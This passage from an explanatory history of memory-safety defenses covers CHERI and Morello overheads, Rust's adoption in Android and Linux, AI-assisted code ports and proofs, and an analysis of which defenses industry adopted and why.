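But Faily disputes the claim that CHERI gives old programs strong security with minimal changes. By default, CHERI addressed only two of the top ten weaknesses on a widely used list, and it did not address use of freed memory. Some compiler settings favored compatibility over protection. A program that stops after an error may also be dangerous if it controls a vehicle. The study did not measure security systematically, because the teams mostly tested whether their software still worked.

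### What Morello measured

Tests on Morello gave a wide range of overheads:

| Test | Effect of using capabilities |
|---|---|
| Reading a capability from fast memory | No slowdown found |
| Calling a function through a capability | Just under 10% slower |
| Six database systems | 20 to 60% slower |
| Python benchmarks, after tuning | 40 to 100% longer |

*Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) reports the first two results and also found that calls between libraries became much slower. Meignan--Masson and colleagues tested the databases, and *CHERI Performance Enhancement for a Bytecode Interpreter* (2023) reports the Python results.

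In the Python tests, the processor executed only 6.6 to 32 percent more instructions, far less than the increase in running time. The paper attributes much of the gap to an inefficient compiler and says better hardware should also help. Larger pointers are a more lasting problem, because a processor's cache can hold only half as many of them. Programs that mostly follow pointers between objects slow down more than those that work through large blocks of data.

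The Morello results therefore do not establish how much CHERI would slow a commercial chip. But a company deciding whether to build one had no better numbers for a processor of this size. An overhead of 20 to 60 percent is well above the 10 percent that Szekeres and colleagues considered the usual limit for wide adoption.

### The British programme and its missing product

Morello was the centerpiece of Digital Security by Design, a programme that the UK government launched in 2019 with £70 million. It was supposed to get CHERI past a deadlock that Faily describes. Software companies wanted evidence that moving to new hardware would be worthwhile, chip makers wanted evidence that customers would buy it, and neither could easily get the evidence they needed without the other.

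The programme produced a good deal of research and attracted more than £238 million in private investment, about twice its target. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (July 2025) concluded that the technology was sound but that no live product used it. The evaluation drew heavily on interviews with people who ran or took part in the programme. They had some reason to judge it favourably, which makes the finding that no products used it more credible.

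The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in its standard processor designs, after which the main mobile operating systems could adopt it. UKRI considered this unlikely in the medium term. The work needed to update existing software was prohibitive, and nobody would do it unless a major supplier of phones or software demanded it.

This is compatible with the report's statement that CHERI requires minimal changes to code, because the number of edited lines is a poor measure of the total work. A phone maker would have to rebuild and test an entire operating system, persuade developers to rebuild and test their apps, and support old and new versions together. Apple did something similar for pointer authentication, but signed pointers stay the same size, so data structures keep their layout. With CHERI, the layout of every structure that contains a pointer changes, as it did with the fat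 pointers of CCured and Cyclone.

Arm's mobile customers could also choose memory tagging, which was less disruptive. It caught most memory errors rather than all spatial ones, but existing apps could run with it largely unchanged.

### Microcontrollers and the RISC-V standard

Microcontrollers, the small processors inside devices such as sensors and industrial equipment, are the nearer route to market. Manufacturers often build all of a device's software together, which makes it easier to change the size of a pointer. Many of these devices also lack the hardware that larger computers use to separate programs.

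Microsoft Research designed CHERIoT for such devices, basing it on a small core that uses RISC-V, an open processor standard. According to *CHERI under Fault Injection*, CHERIoT protects against temporal errors and can isolate software in compartments. The British programme paid for two test boards with RISC-V microcontrollers, and UKRI credits this work with prompting the first announcements of commercial CHERI products.

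Those products took longer than planned. By July 2025, three companies had announced CHERI processors for release that year. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026), presented at a conference in April 2026, still listed ICENI, one of the leading chips, as a prototype and others as in design. The first obstacle it listed was the lack of finished chips, including any that could run Linux.

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that adoption was growing but that most of it was evaluations, prototypes and early pilots. Software was advancing faster than hardware, and most organizations still used development boards or reprogrammable chips. The alliance exists to promote CHERI, so it is unlikely to have understated CHERI's progress. In October, Meignan--Masson and colleagues still described CHERI as available only on research hardware.

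The RISC-V standard was also unfinished in early 2026. Finney counted the work on it among the year's main advances, because a common design would let companies share compilers and operating systems instead of maintaining a version for each chip. But the alliance's assessment listed incomplete standardization as a barrier, along with a shortage of skilled people and weak commercial demand.

CHERI's best market may be old C and C++ code that a company depends on but does not own. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026) makes this argument for a future in which AI still cannot rewrite open-source software at scale. The argument is weaker if AI can, because rewritten programs run on existing processors.

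## 2010 to 2026: memory-safe languages enter systems software

Languages that prevent memory errors without special hardware are older than C, and by the 2000s programmers wrote most business and web software in such languages. But operating systems and browsers were still written in C and C++.

Most safe languages rely on a garbage collector, which can pause a program at a bad moment, needs spare memory and normally runs on top of an operating system. Systems programmers also need exact control over memory layout, for example to match the format of a network packet, and languages like Java give them little of it. Any new component must also exchange pointers with millions of lines of existing C, which is awkward if a collector may move or free the objects they point to.

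Having to replace a whole kernel was probably a bigger obstacle than speed. Cody Cutler, Frans Kaashoek and Robert Morris of MIT wrote a Unix-like kernel in Go, a garbage-collected language, and reported in 2018 that parts of it ran 5 to 15 percent slower than nearly identical C code. A company that wanted memory safety this way would have had to replace its entire kernel, but with Rust it could replace one piece at a time.

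### Ownership, borrowing and unsafe code

The Rust compiler works out in advance when the program should free each object. Every object has one owner, usually a variable, and the program frees the object when the owner's part of the code ends. Other code can borrow the object through a reference, but no reference may outlive the object. This example breaks that rule:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");
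let who = &name;       // borrow the string
drop(name);            // free it
println!("{who}");     // use it after the free
```

The function `drop` takes ownership of the string and frees it while `who` still refers to it, so the compiler rejects the program. The equivalent C code would compile and then read whatever was in the freed memory. Without its last line, the Rust version would compile too, because a borrow ends when the program last uses the reference. The compiler does these checks before the program runs, so they add no run-time overhead. Rust does check array indexes at run time, as Elliott's ALGOL compiler did in 1963.

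A second rule allows an object to have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it. A program therefore cannot keep a pointer into a table while other code enlarges the table and moves it elsewhere, which is a common cause of temporal errors in C++.

The rules also reject some correct programs. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* explains that a programmer can sometimes prove that code is safe when the compiler cannot. Programmers put such code in `unsafe` blocks, where they can use raw pointers and call C functions. Most of the compiler's other checks still apply there. Programmers usually keep these blocks small and wrap them in functions that safe code cannot misuse.

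Calls from Rust to other languages are a weak point. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found errors in 37 libraries that made such calls, including three libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day. Many of the errors broke Rust's rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory.

Most of Rust's ideas predated it. Since around 1990, researchers had studied types that limit how often a program may use a value, and Cyclone, the safe dialect of C, had tracked the region of memory in which each pointer was valid. Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, began combining such ideas in 2006 as a personal project. Mozilla announced Rust in 2010, and the language's developers removed an early garbage collector before releasing version 1.0 in 2015.

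Mozilla could also use Rust in its own product, Firefox, which added a small Rust component for reading video files in 2016 and a new Rust engine for page styles in 2017. The style engine used several processor cores at once, which Mozilla had twice tried and failed to achieve in C++. Rust's rules also prevent threads from changing the same data at the same time, so Rust offered Mozilla speed as well as safety.

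### Android and the age of code

Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reported that memory errors had made up almost the same share of vulnerabilities for over a decade, despite tools and training. In Android, they accounted for 76 percent of vulnerabilities in 2019. Google began supporting Rust in Android in 2021, mainly for new code, and left most of the old C and C++ in place. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20 percent by 2025.

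The share fell quickly because most vulnerabilities are in recent code. Google's 2024 analysis assumed that developers find a roughly constant fraction of the remaining bugs each year. If bugs survive T years on average, the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/T). With T at 2.5 years, e^(−2), or about 14 percent, remain after five years. Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. When programmers stop adding unsafe code, the number of vulnerabilities therefore falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

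The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so their share did not fall simply because other vulnerabilities had become more common. The decay model is less certain for code that few people examine. The FreeBSD flaw that an AI model exploited in 2026 had survived for 17 years, and attackers with such models may now search old code much more thoroughly than attackers did in the years Google's data covers.

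By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The Rust bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it, because the allocator places inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory.

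One bug is a small sample, but statistical uncertainty alone cannot explain the gap. Even the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.1 bugs per million lines, roughly 1/900 of the figure for C and C++. The Rust code is also younger, so developers have had less time to find its bugs. But if bugs in Rust also survived for 2.5 years on average, developers would already have found over half of those in two-year-old code. Age might therefore account for a factor of two or three in a roughly thousandfold gap.

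Google's productivity figures are harder to interpret. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in code review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes. Vander Stoep compared only Google's Android developers, many of whom used both languages.

But Google did not assign tasks to languages at random. A change to a new Rust service may be easier to get right than a change of the same size to a 15-year-old C++ program, and the developers who chose Rust early may have been unusually keen or skilled. The data are good evidence that Rust did not slow Google down, but they do not establish that another company would cut its rollback rate to a quarter by switching.

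### A second language in Linux

In 2021, Miguel Ojeda proposed adding Rust support to Linux, and Torvalds accepted it as an experiment in version 6.1, released in December 2022. Google paid for Ojeda to work on it full-time, the kind of support PaX's developers said they never got.

The main argument was about maintenance. Linux developers often change the kernel's internal C functions, and each change can break Rust code that calls them. Some C maintainers did not want to learn Rust to fix that code, or to depend on others to fix it. Rust's developers also needed to know exactly which code owned an object and when it could be freed, but in some parts of the kernel the maintainers knew those rules and had not written them down.

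In early 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the Linux kernel code that lets devices access memory directly, refused to accept a Rust interface to it. He compared a kernel written in two languages to a cancer, but said he was not criticizing Rust itself. Torvalds replied that maintainers did not have to deal with Rust but could not stop Rust code elsewhere in the kernel from using their functions. Hellwig stepped down as maintainer soon afterward. Several Rust developers had already left after earlier arguments.

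The Linux kernel's leading developers agreed in December 2025 that Rust was no longer experimental. That month the project published its first vulnerability in Rust code. The flaw was in an `unsafe` part of an Android driver and could crash the system. The project published 159 vulnerabilities in C code the same day, but the kernel contained too little Rust for the comparison to mean much. Most of Linux is still C, and Rust is spreading mainly through new drivers. According to Vander Stoep, Android's first production driver in Rust shipped with Android's version of Linux 6.12.

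### Advice from the US government

The National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022, and the White House published a report in favor of them in February 2024. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI called it dangerous to start a new product for critical infrastructure in a memory-unsafe language when safer ones were available. They also asked makers of existing products to publish a plan for memory safety by January 1, 2026.

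None of this was binding. It came after Mozilla, Microsoft and Google had committed to Rust, so it cannot explain their decisions. It may have given engineers elsewhere an argument to use with their managers, but there is little direct evidence that it changed what companies built.

### AI and the price of a rewrite

Google left old C and C++ code in place because rewriting it by hand was too expensive. In 2024 DARPA started its TRACTOR programme to automate translation into Rust. According to *Ghosts in the Silicon* (Hall, 2026), the translated program must behave like the original on legitimate input and run fast, and it should read like Rust written by a skilled programmer.

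Dan Wallach, who runs the programme, showed why these goals are difficult with an example in a 2026 talk. A C program copies a password from the user into an 8-byte array, compares it with the correct password and sets a variable called `success` if they match. A longer input can overflow into `success`, which lets in an attacker who doesn't know the password. A mechanical translator could keep the array and the copy inside an `unsafe` block, which would preserve the bug. The version in the talk uses an ordinary Rust string, which has no fixed size to exceed. Even the correct password overflows the original array, because its eight characters need a ninth byte for the terminating zero. The translator therefore has to infer the intended behaviour, which the C code does not correctly express.

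The largest test of an AI-assisted port in 2026 started from Zig, not C. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, mixes objects that a garbage collector manages with memory that programmers free by hand. Bun (2026) listed a series of resulting temporal errors, and explained that the team already ran AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) reports the main figures for the port:

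| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Zig code translated | 535,496 lines |
| Time until the new version replaced the old in the main code | 11 days |
| AI use at list prices | About $165,000, or 31 cents a line |
| Estimate for doing it by hand | Three developers for about a year |
| Code inside `unsafe` blocks | About 27,000 lines, or 4% |
| Known regressions, since fixed | 19 |

One AI agent wrote code, two looked for mistakes and another applied the fixes. The port passed Bun's existing tests on six platforms before the team adopted it. Anthropic owns Bun and made the model that did most of the work, so it had a commercial interest in a good result. In late July, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) pointed out that the Rust version was still unreleased and that the number of unmerged changes from Bun's automated account had nearly doubled in 18 days. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred,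 Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the Rust version's release on August 20. Preparing it for release had taken 14 weeks, far longer than the translation.

Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, blamed Bun's problems on the quality of its code, which he wrote had horrified the Zig team (Kelley 2026, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*). Bun's developers did not blame Zig either. Rust should help them with errors inside their own code, but many of the listed bugs arose when JavaScript code unexpectedly changed something that Bun was using. Bun's JavaScript engine comes from a C++ project, and Rust's compiler cannot fully check how Bun's Rust code interacts with it.

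AI also made it easier to write new Rust. When an AI agent breaks one of the compiler's rules, it immediately gets a specific error message. Matsakis (2026) argues in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* that this makes Rust well suited to agents. He quotes David Tolnay's report that Meta's engineers had already written twice as much Rust in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined. Some of that increase must come from AI writing more code in every language.

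Rewriting old code loses the benefit of age that Google observed in Android. Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, replaced the standard GNU command-line utilities and `sudo` with versions that volunteers and companies had written in Rust, mostly by hand. The new `date` command ignored an option that reports a file's last modification time, which stopped some computers from checking for updates automatically. The new `sudo` could display a partly typed password if the user waited too long. Rust's compiler cannot detect either mistake, because neither involved accessing the wrong memory.

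Rewriting the GNU utilities was also unlikely to improve memory safety much, because they had been the most reliable programs in the 1995 Wisconsin fuzzing tests. A library that reads complicated, untrusted files is a better candidate. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images.

### Proofs for code that stays in C

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem demonstrated an alternative to rewriting software in memory-safe languages. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model wrote mathematical proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Formal verification had previously required years of expert work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

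The project started from the short test functions that developers had written for OSS-Fuzz. Claude proved that no input below 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, whereas a fuzzer only runs the functions on many inputs. A small, separate program checked every step, so a mistake by the model could not produce a false proof. When a proof failed because the code was wrong, Claude fixed the bug and tried again. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat, and wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

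EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test functions and only the library code those functions reach. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors and to a model of Linux, whereas most people run these libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm chips. Within those limits, the guarantee is stronger than Rust's because it covers the compiled program and doesn't depend on a correct compiler.

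A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that choosing the right statement has become the hard part now that AI can write the proofs. Memory safety is unusually easy to specify, since "never reads or writes outside its objects" means much the same for every program. But proving that `date` behaves correctly would require someone to write down what each of its options should do.

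Google DeepMind went beyond memory safety in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves, from unmodified machine code, that the encryption library of the messaging app Signal has properties such as keeping old messages secret after an attacker steals a key. People had to approve the specifications, and the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves.

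### Memory errors beneath safe Rust

Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced on November 9, 2026 that it had found memory errors in Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. Bae traces the errors to `unsafe` code in the library that wrongly relied on other code not to panic (Rust's term for stopping on an error), on types written by the library's users to behave correctly, or on the underlying system.

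A panic can cause a memory error, for example, when a library function replaces each object in an array by passing it to a function that the caller supplies.

1. The library copies an object out of the array and gives the copy to the caller's function, which now owns it. The old bytes are still in the array.
2. The caller's function panics, and Rust frees the object as it cleans up.
3. Rust then cleans up the array, finds the old bytes and frees the same object again.

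The caller wrote only safe code. The fault is in the library, which should have marked the array slot as empty before step 1. Experts knew about this kind of mistake long before 2026. According to Georgia Tech, Rudra, an earlier tool by Bae's team, searched 43,000 Rust packages for this pattern and two others and found 264 memory-safety bugs, including two in the standard library.

Researchers also found errors in the compiler itself that autumn. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes one, reported in October, that let safe code read freed memory. Rust's developers gave it high priority but said that only deliberately malicious code was likely to exploit it. Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) on December 2. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude had tried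 to prove that safe Rust was sound and found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that read freed memory.

The compiler bugs matter most to people who run untrusted Rust code and rely on the compiler to confine it. The library bugs are more worrying for ordinary developers, who are not trying to exploit their own compiler, although a program must use the affected function in an unusual way to trigger the bug.

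A program written entirely in safe Rust can therefore have memory errors only if the compiler, or some `unsafe` code it depends on, is faulty. This is still a major improvement on C, where a mistake in almost any line can corrupt memory. It is also consistent with Google's Android figures, which are counts of actual vulnerabilities and do not depend on Rust being perfect.

Counts of published vulnerabilities can obscure this difference because Rust and C developers treat potential memory errors differently (Kobzol, 2026, *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*). Rust developers consider a library faulty if any safe program could misuse it to cause a memory error, even if no known program does. C developers usually blame the caller, since even `memcpy` can overflow a buffer if the caller passes the wrong length.

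Rust's smaller trusted core also gives researchers a clear target for formal proofs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes an effort to prove that the library's code is safe, but Kani, one of the main tools used in that effort, cannot yet detect data races or violations of Rust's pointer-aliasing rules.

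## What predicted adoption

Rust spread even though using it means writing new code, while industry never adopted several defenses that worked on existing code. In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues expected something closer to the opposite, calling it unrealistic to rewrite vulnerable programs in safe languages and hoping for better ways to protect existing C and C++ code.

"SoK: Eternal War in Memory" also tried to explain why companies had ignored so many published defenses. Defenses with an average overhead above roughly 10 percent tended not to be widely adopted. Some people put the limit at 5 percent, and the rules of the BlueHat Prize, a Microsoft contest for new defenses, supported that view. Compatibility mattered at least as much. A practical defense had to require no changes to source code, work with old libraries, handle each library separately and never stop a correct program.

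### Where the 5 and 10 percent limits came from

These are some of the defenses that Szekeres and colleagues compared:

| Defense | Average overhead | Worst overhead | Compatibility problem | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEP | 0% | 0% | Programs that generate code | Yes |
| ASLR for libraries | 0% | 0% | Needs relocatable code | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | None | Yes |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | Error handling | No |
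| ASLR for 32-bit main programs | 10% | 26% | Needs relocatable code | No |
| Write Integrity Testing (WIT) | 10% | 25% | Old libraries, separate builds | No |
| CFI, 2005 prototype | 16% | 45% | Old libraries, separate builds | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | None | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | Old libraries | No |

Every defense in use had an average overhead of about zero, and the fastest unused one, the shadow stack, had an overhead of 5 percent. Szekeres and colleagues measured that 5 percent with a compiler plug-in they had written themselves, not with a finished product that companies had turned down. The comparison therefore fits a limit of 2 percent as well as a limit of 10. Both limits describe what companies had accepted so far, and companies might have tolerated more overhead for a better defense.

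The comparison also cannot separate the effect of speed from that of compatibility, because most of the slower defenses had compatibility problems too. Position-independent executables give better evidence about speed. Linux distributions mostly left them off on 32-bit PCs and later turned them on for 64-bit PCs, where the slowdown was much smaller.

### WIT, the fast defense that nobody used

WIT, published in 2008, is the best evidence that compatibility problems alone can keep a defense from being adopted. WIT's compiler works out which objects each write instruction may legitimately change and gives those objects a shared number. At run time, each write goes ahead only if its target has that number. The copy in `greet` may write to `name` but never to a return address, so the overflow stops at the end of the array.

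WIT checks indirect calls much as CFI does. According to Szekeres and colleagues, it protected a program's jumps as strictly as the 2005 CFI prototype with a shadow stack, but with 10 percent overhead instead of 21 percent. It also stopped many data-only attacks, which CFI does not address.

Computing WIT's numbers requires analyzing the whole program, including every library. An object created by an unprotected library has no number, so a legal write to it stops the program. A faster version of WIT would have had the same compatibility problem, so overhead probably wasn't what kept it out of products. Szekeres and colleagues judged that PointGuard, which encrypted stored pointers, also failed mainly for lack of compatibility.

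Microsoft accepted a looser rule in Control Flow Guard so that protected and unprotected code could run together. Engineers at Trail of Bits couldn't get Clang's stricter version to work, although they noted that Google's Chrome team had done so on a very large program. Strict rules are feasible for a company that can rebuild everything and pay people to fix what breaks.

### Twelve defenses compared

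The next table adds later defenses and more of the possible explanations. The entries for partial deployment and false positives are rough judgments.

| Defense | Outcome by late 2026 | Typical overhead | Changes to existing source | Useful when partly deployed | False positives | Who decides | Attack shortly before adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Default | Under 1% | None | Yes | Almost none | Compiler and system makers | Worms, for Microsoft |
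| DEP | Default | About 0% | Few | Partly | Some | System makers | Worms |
| PIE on 64-bit Linux | Default | 2 to 4% | Almost none | Partly | Almost none | Distributions | No |
| OSS-Fuzz | Widely used | None for users | Short test functions | Yes | Almost none | Each project | Heartbleed |
| Site isolation | Default on desktops | 2% slower pages, 12% more memory | None for websites | Yes | Few | Browser makers | Spectre |
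| Kernel page-table isolation | Default where needed | About 5% | None outside the kernel | Yes | Almost none | Kernel developers | Meltdown |
| Apple's memory tagging | Default on new iPhones | About 2% | None for most apps | Yes | Few | Apple | Spyware |
| Rust | Spreading in new code | Mainly array checks | Rewriting, if old code is to benefit | Yes | Only during compilation | Each project | No |
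| CFI, 2005 design | Shipped in looser forms | 16% | None | Little | Yes | System makers | No |
| WIT | Never shipped | 10% | None | Little | Yes | Nobody took it up | Not adopted |
| Intel MPX | Withdrawn | 47 to 152% | Some | Partly | Yes | Each developer | No |
| CHERI | Prototypes | 20 to 60% for databases | Few lines | Little | Some | Chip and system makers together | Not adopted |

The amount of source code that a defense requires developers to change predicts adoption very poorly. WIT required no changes and was not adopted, whereas Rust was adopted even though it can require a complete rewrite. Slowdown is a much better predictor. The eight adopted defenses typically slow programs by about 5 percent or less, and the four others by 10 percent or more. Site isolation uses extra memory, but this is barely an exception because Szekeres and colleagues had already judged memory use to be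 far less of an obstacle than running time.

But whether a defense is useful when only partly deployed separates the adopted defenses from the neglected ones almost as well, and twelve cases are too few to distinguish the two explanations. The cases are also well-documented successes and failures rather than a random sample, and anyone setting a threshold between 5 and 10 percent today already knows which defenses were adopted.

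Low overhead is also partly a result of adoption. Once a company commits to a defense, its engineers spend years making it faster, as Apple did when it designed a processor around memory tagging. Memory tagging was far slower on the Pixel 8's fastest core. Research groups rarely have the resources for this work, so a prototype with 16 percent overhead and a product with 2 percent may differ more in engineering than in design.

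Control over the default helps to explain who did the work of deploying a defense. A distribution, a browser maker or Apple could make the change once for all users and fix whatever broke. Individual developers had to opt in to MPX, and few did. OSS-Fuzz and Rust also depended on individual projects opting in, but they gave those projects benefits besides protecting users. OSS-Fuzz supplied confirmed bug reports for free, and Rust let Mozilla use several processor cores safely.

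### Why MPX failed and Rust spread

Szekeres and colleagues wrote that hardware support makes the overhead of a security policy negligible. That was true of DEP, which adds one bit to an entry that the processor reads anyway, but not of MPX, which still had to fetch bounds from tables and run extra instructions for each check. Developers also already had AddressSanitizer, which needed no new processor.

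The same survey excluded new hardware features as unrealistic. Processor makers have since added shadow stacks, pointer authentication and memory tagging, all of which check less than MPX tried to. Hardware support seems to help most when the check is simple and existing programs can run largely unchanged.

Rust is an exception to the rule against source changes because its users mostly left old code alone. Google's Android programmers had to write new components in some language, so choosing Rust for them did not require a rewrite. Each component was safer as soon as it shipped, even with millions of lines of C and C++ around it. Checked C's benefits depended on programmers converting code that already worked, even though it looked more compatible because it kept the old language. The amount of existing code that programmers must revise before seeing any benefit therefore predicts adoption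 better than the total amount of new code.

### KAISER and Meltdown

Kernel page-table isolation reached users much faster than any other academic design in the table. Before it, operating systems had for years placed the kernel in part of every program's address space. The page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones, marked that part as off limits. This arrangement saved time because the processor could keep the same tables when a program called the kernel.

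It also helped attackers find the kernel in memory, which defeated the kernel's ASLR. In one attack, a program tries to read a kernel address twice and times the errors. If the address is in use, the processor caches its translation on the first attempt, so the second error arrives sooner.

Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, in *KASLR is Dead* (2017), presented a remedy from Graz University of Technology called KAISER. It gives each process two sets of page tables:

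1. While the program runs, the processor uses a set that leaves out nearly all of the kernel.
2. When the program calls the kernel, a small piece of code that stays visible switches to the full set.
3. The kernel switches back before the program resumes.

The Graz group built KAISER to hide the kernel's addresses from user programs, which was difficult while the kernel was mapped into every program's address space. Meltdown turned out to exploit the same mapping to read the kernel's data. On affected processors, a program's instructions could run ahead of the permission check and leave traces of a secret byte in the cache, much as in a Spectre attack. KAISER blocked this too, because it removed most of the kernel from the address space the program ran in.

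Gruss posted the code to Linux's developers in May 2017. On October 31, Dave Hansen, the Intel engineer who later removed MPX, posted his own version, which he described only as a protection for kernel addresses (Hansen 2017, *KAISER*). By then Intel had known for months about Meltdown, which was not yet public. LWN's article *KAISER* reported in November that the academic version had not been suitable for the main kernel and that Hansen had heavily modified it.

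Researchers disclosed Meltdown on January 3, 2018. *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (Gregg, 2018) reports tests from that month of released kernels with the new protection. Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, called the slowdowns the largest he had ever seen in a kernel. Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* tracked the effect across the computers the company monitors for its customers.

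| Measured by | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gruss and colleagues | Their own tests | 0.28% overhead |
| Hansen | Typical tasks | About 5% overhead |
| Hansen | Network traffic within one machine, the worst case | About 30% overhead |
| Hansen | One short kernel call, repeated | 73% overhead, or 136% without a processor feature called PCID |
| Gregg | MySQL database | 5% overhead |
| Gregg | Stress test of an application | 25% overhead |
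| Gregg | Artificial test, the worst case | Over 800% overhead |
| Datadog | Average monitored computer | Under 1 percentage point more processor use |

Hansen rejected the figure of 0.28 percent. The overhead varies with how often a program calls the kernel and whether the processor must discard its stored address translations at each switch. Processors with PCID can keep them. Gregg expected Netflix's servers to lose between 0.1 and 6 percent of their performance, and less than 2 percent after tuning.

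An overhead of 30 percent on some tasks would normally have ruled out enabling a defense by default. Linux's developers probably would not have accepted it just to hide kernel addresses, especially since attackers had other ways to find them. But Meltdown let attackers read the kernel's contents, and nobody could fix the processors already in use. A company that finds a memory error usually has an easier choice, because it can patch that bug and postpone the general defense.

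KAISER also met the other conditions for quick adoption. It required no changes to ordinary programs, each protected machine benefited immediately, and kernel developers could switch it on for everyone. Administrators who found it too slow could switch it off.

### When attacks speed things up

Meltdown, Spectre, Heartbleed and the Windows worms all led to faster adoption of some defense. But attacks were common throughout this period, so one can be found before nearly any defense's adoption. Other attacks did not bring quick adoption. The Morris worm exploited a stack overflow in 1988, but a practical stack canary did not appear for almost another decade. Abadi and colleagues found that CFI would have stopped Slammer and Blaster, yet Microsoft did not ship a form of it until 2014.

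Attacks seem to lead to adoption when somebody already has a working defense. Google had nearly finished site isolation when researchers disclosed Spectre, and Hansen could start from KAISER's code. After the Morris worm, programmers had only patches. Attacks appear to change how much overhead and breakage companies will accept, but they do little to shorten the years of engineering a defense requires. Rust and 64-bit PIE spread without a comparable emergency.

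### Did stronger defenses do better?

A defense's strength against attackers predicted very little about whether industry adopted it, and the most widely used defenses were among the weakest. Szekeres and colleagues put stack canaries and Windows's checks of error handlers in the weakest group of control-flow protections, and by 2012 more than 90 percent of the Windows files that Cevik checked had them.

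Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) studied the strength of defenses more systematically in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*. They drew a graph of what an attacker can do with a memory error, with more than 50 steps that a defense might block, and mapped 40 defenses onto it. For each defense, a program removed the blocked steps and searched for any remaining route to the attacker's goals. They called a design fragile if the program found such a route under the defense's own assumptions.

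A few designs blocked every attack route without help from protections such as DEP. They included Rust, the C system CCured, data-flow integrity and MvArmor, which runs several differently arranged copies of a program and compares them. Only Rust is widely used. Data-flow integrity, which checks that the right instruction last wrote each value, had an average overhead of 104 percent in the 2013 comparison. WIT was highly effective against control-flow hijacking, though attackers could still misuse its unchecked reads.

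Stronger designs tend to check more operations and need more information about the program, so they are usually slower and less compatible. A company that chose only by speed and compatibility would produce this same pattern, so the pattern does not show that companies preferred weak protection. The graph also shows only whether a route exists, not how much work it takes, so a defense with a known gap may still stop most real attacks.

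Replacing C code gradually made Rust practical, but the same graph shows that this can leave gaps that neither the Rust nor the C code had alone. Jacobs and colleagues combined safe Rust with C code protected by fine-grained CFI and a hardware shadow stack. Each part resisted control-flow hijacking alone, but the combination did not, because buggy C code could corrupt a pointer that Rust code then called without a check. Of the 55 minimal sets of defenses they found that would fully protect the C code by itself, only four blocked every attack route when it was combined with Rust. The test assumes no barrier between the two languages, so a sandboxed C library would be safer.

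Low overhead doesn't guarantee adoption. According to Jacobs and colleagues, many graphics processors still lack DEP and read-only code, protections that PCs have had for two decades at almost no overhead. CFI is of little use on those processors, because an attacker who can overwrite a program's instructions doesn't need to corrupt a pointer to them.

### Who pays when software fails

A company that makes its product 10 percent slower may lose customers, but when attackers exploit the product, its users suffer most of the damage. The Slammer worm disrupted other businesses' cash machines and flights. Buyers also can't easily see whether a program uses CFI or how many memory errors it contains, so a safer product is hard to sell at a higher price.

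*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the British government's technology department (DSIT), found that many of the significant barriers to CHERI were economic rather than technical. Consumers were not asking for more secure hardware because they were largely unaware of the risks. Engineers and security staff knew about CHERI, but senior managers often did not. In phones, CHERI would compete for chip space with features that customers wanted more.

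A year later Apple gave up chip space for memory tagging, so the space it needs does not always prevent adoption. Apple sells the whole phone and promotes its security, so it has more to gain than a company that supplies only the processor. DSIT suggested that governments could create demand by asking for memory safety in the products they buy.

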